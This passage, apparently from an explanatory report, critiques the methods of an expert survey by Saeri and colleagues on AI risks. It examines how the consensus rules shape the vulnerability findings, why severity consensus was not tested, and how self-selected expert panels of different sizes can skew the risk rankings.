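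| Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Median | Within one point | On the median | 90% condition only | With "more than 50%" | With "more than 60%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 37, 55 | 5 | 92% | 55% | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |
| 3, 25, 45, 25, 2 | 3 | 95% | 45% | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |

Experts rating vulnerability reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but in only 14% where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

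The consensus rule may have produced some of this pattern. When the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, because the scale has nothing higher. The "more than 50%" condition is then almost always met, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require half the experts to choose 3. The 90% condition is harder to meet at a median of 5, because "within one point" covers only two of the five ratings there, compared with three around a median of 3. The difference between 81% and 14% is therefore strong evidence of real agreement at the top of the scale if the team counted consensus by the 90% condition alone, but weaker evidence if it also required a majority on the median.

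Consensus was not tested for severity because experts distributed probabilities across the five levels instead of choosing one. The finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore based on averages and does not show that the experts agreed.

#### Letting experts rate only their own fields

Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. This kept a privacy specialist from guessing about bioweapons, but it also meant a different panel judged each risk. The panels ranged from 34 members for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If opinions varied equally in both, the margin of error for the smaller panel would be about 2.2 times as large.

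The more serious problem is that different panels rated different risks, so a ranking of the risks also reflects differences between the panels. Under pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was 12% for both environmental harm and dangerous capabilities. At most 34 people rated the first and at most 120 the second. If those who study environmental harm are unusually worried about it, or readier to give high ratings, the tie may be due more to who answered than to how dangerous the two risks are. Saeri and colleagues accept that people may be especially concerned about their own fields.

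"Own field" was a loose category, however, because experts chose their areas themselves and claimed an average of 8.4 of the 24. Many must have rated several of the same risks, so an analyst could compare two risks using only the people who rated both. A worried expert would then raise both figures instead of just one. Alternatively, a random subset of the panel could rate all 24 risks, which would show how much the rankings depend on letting people choose.
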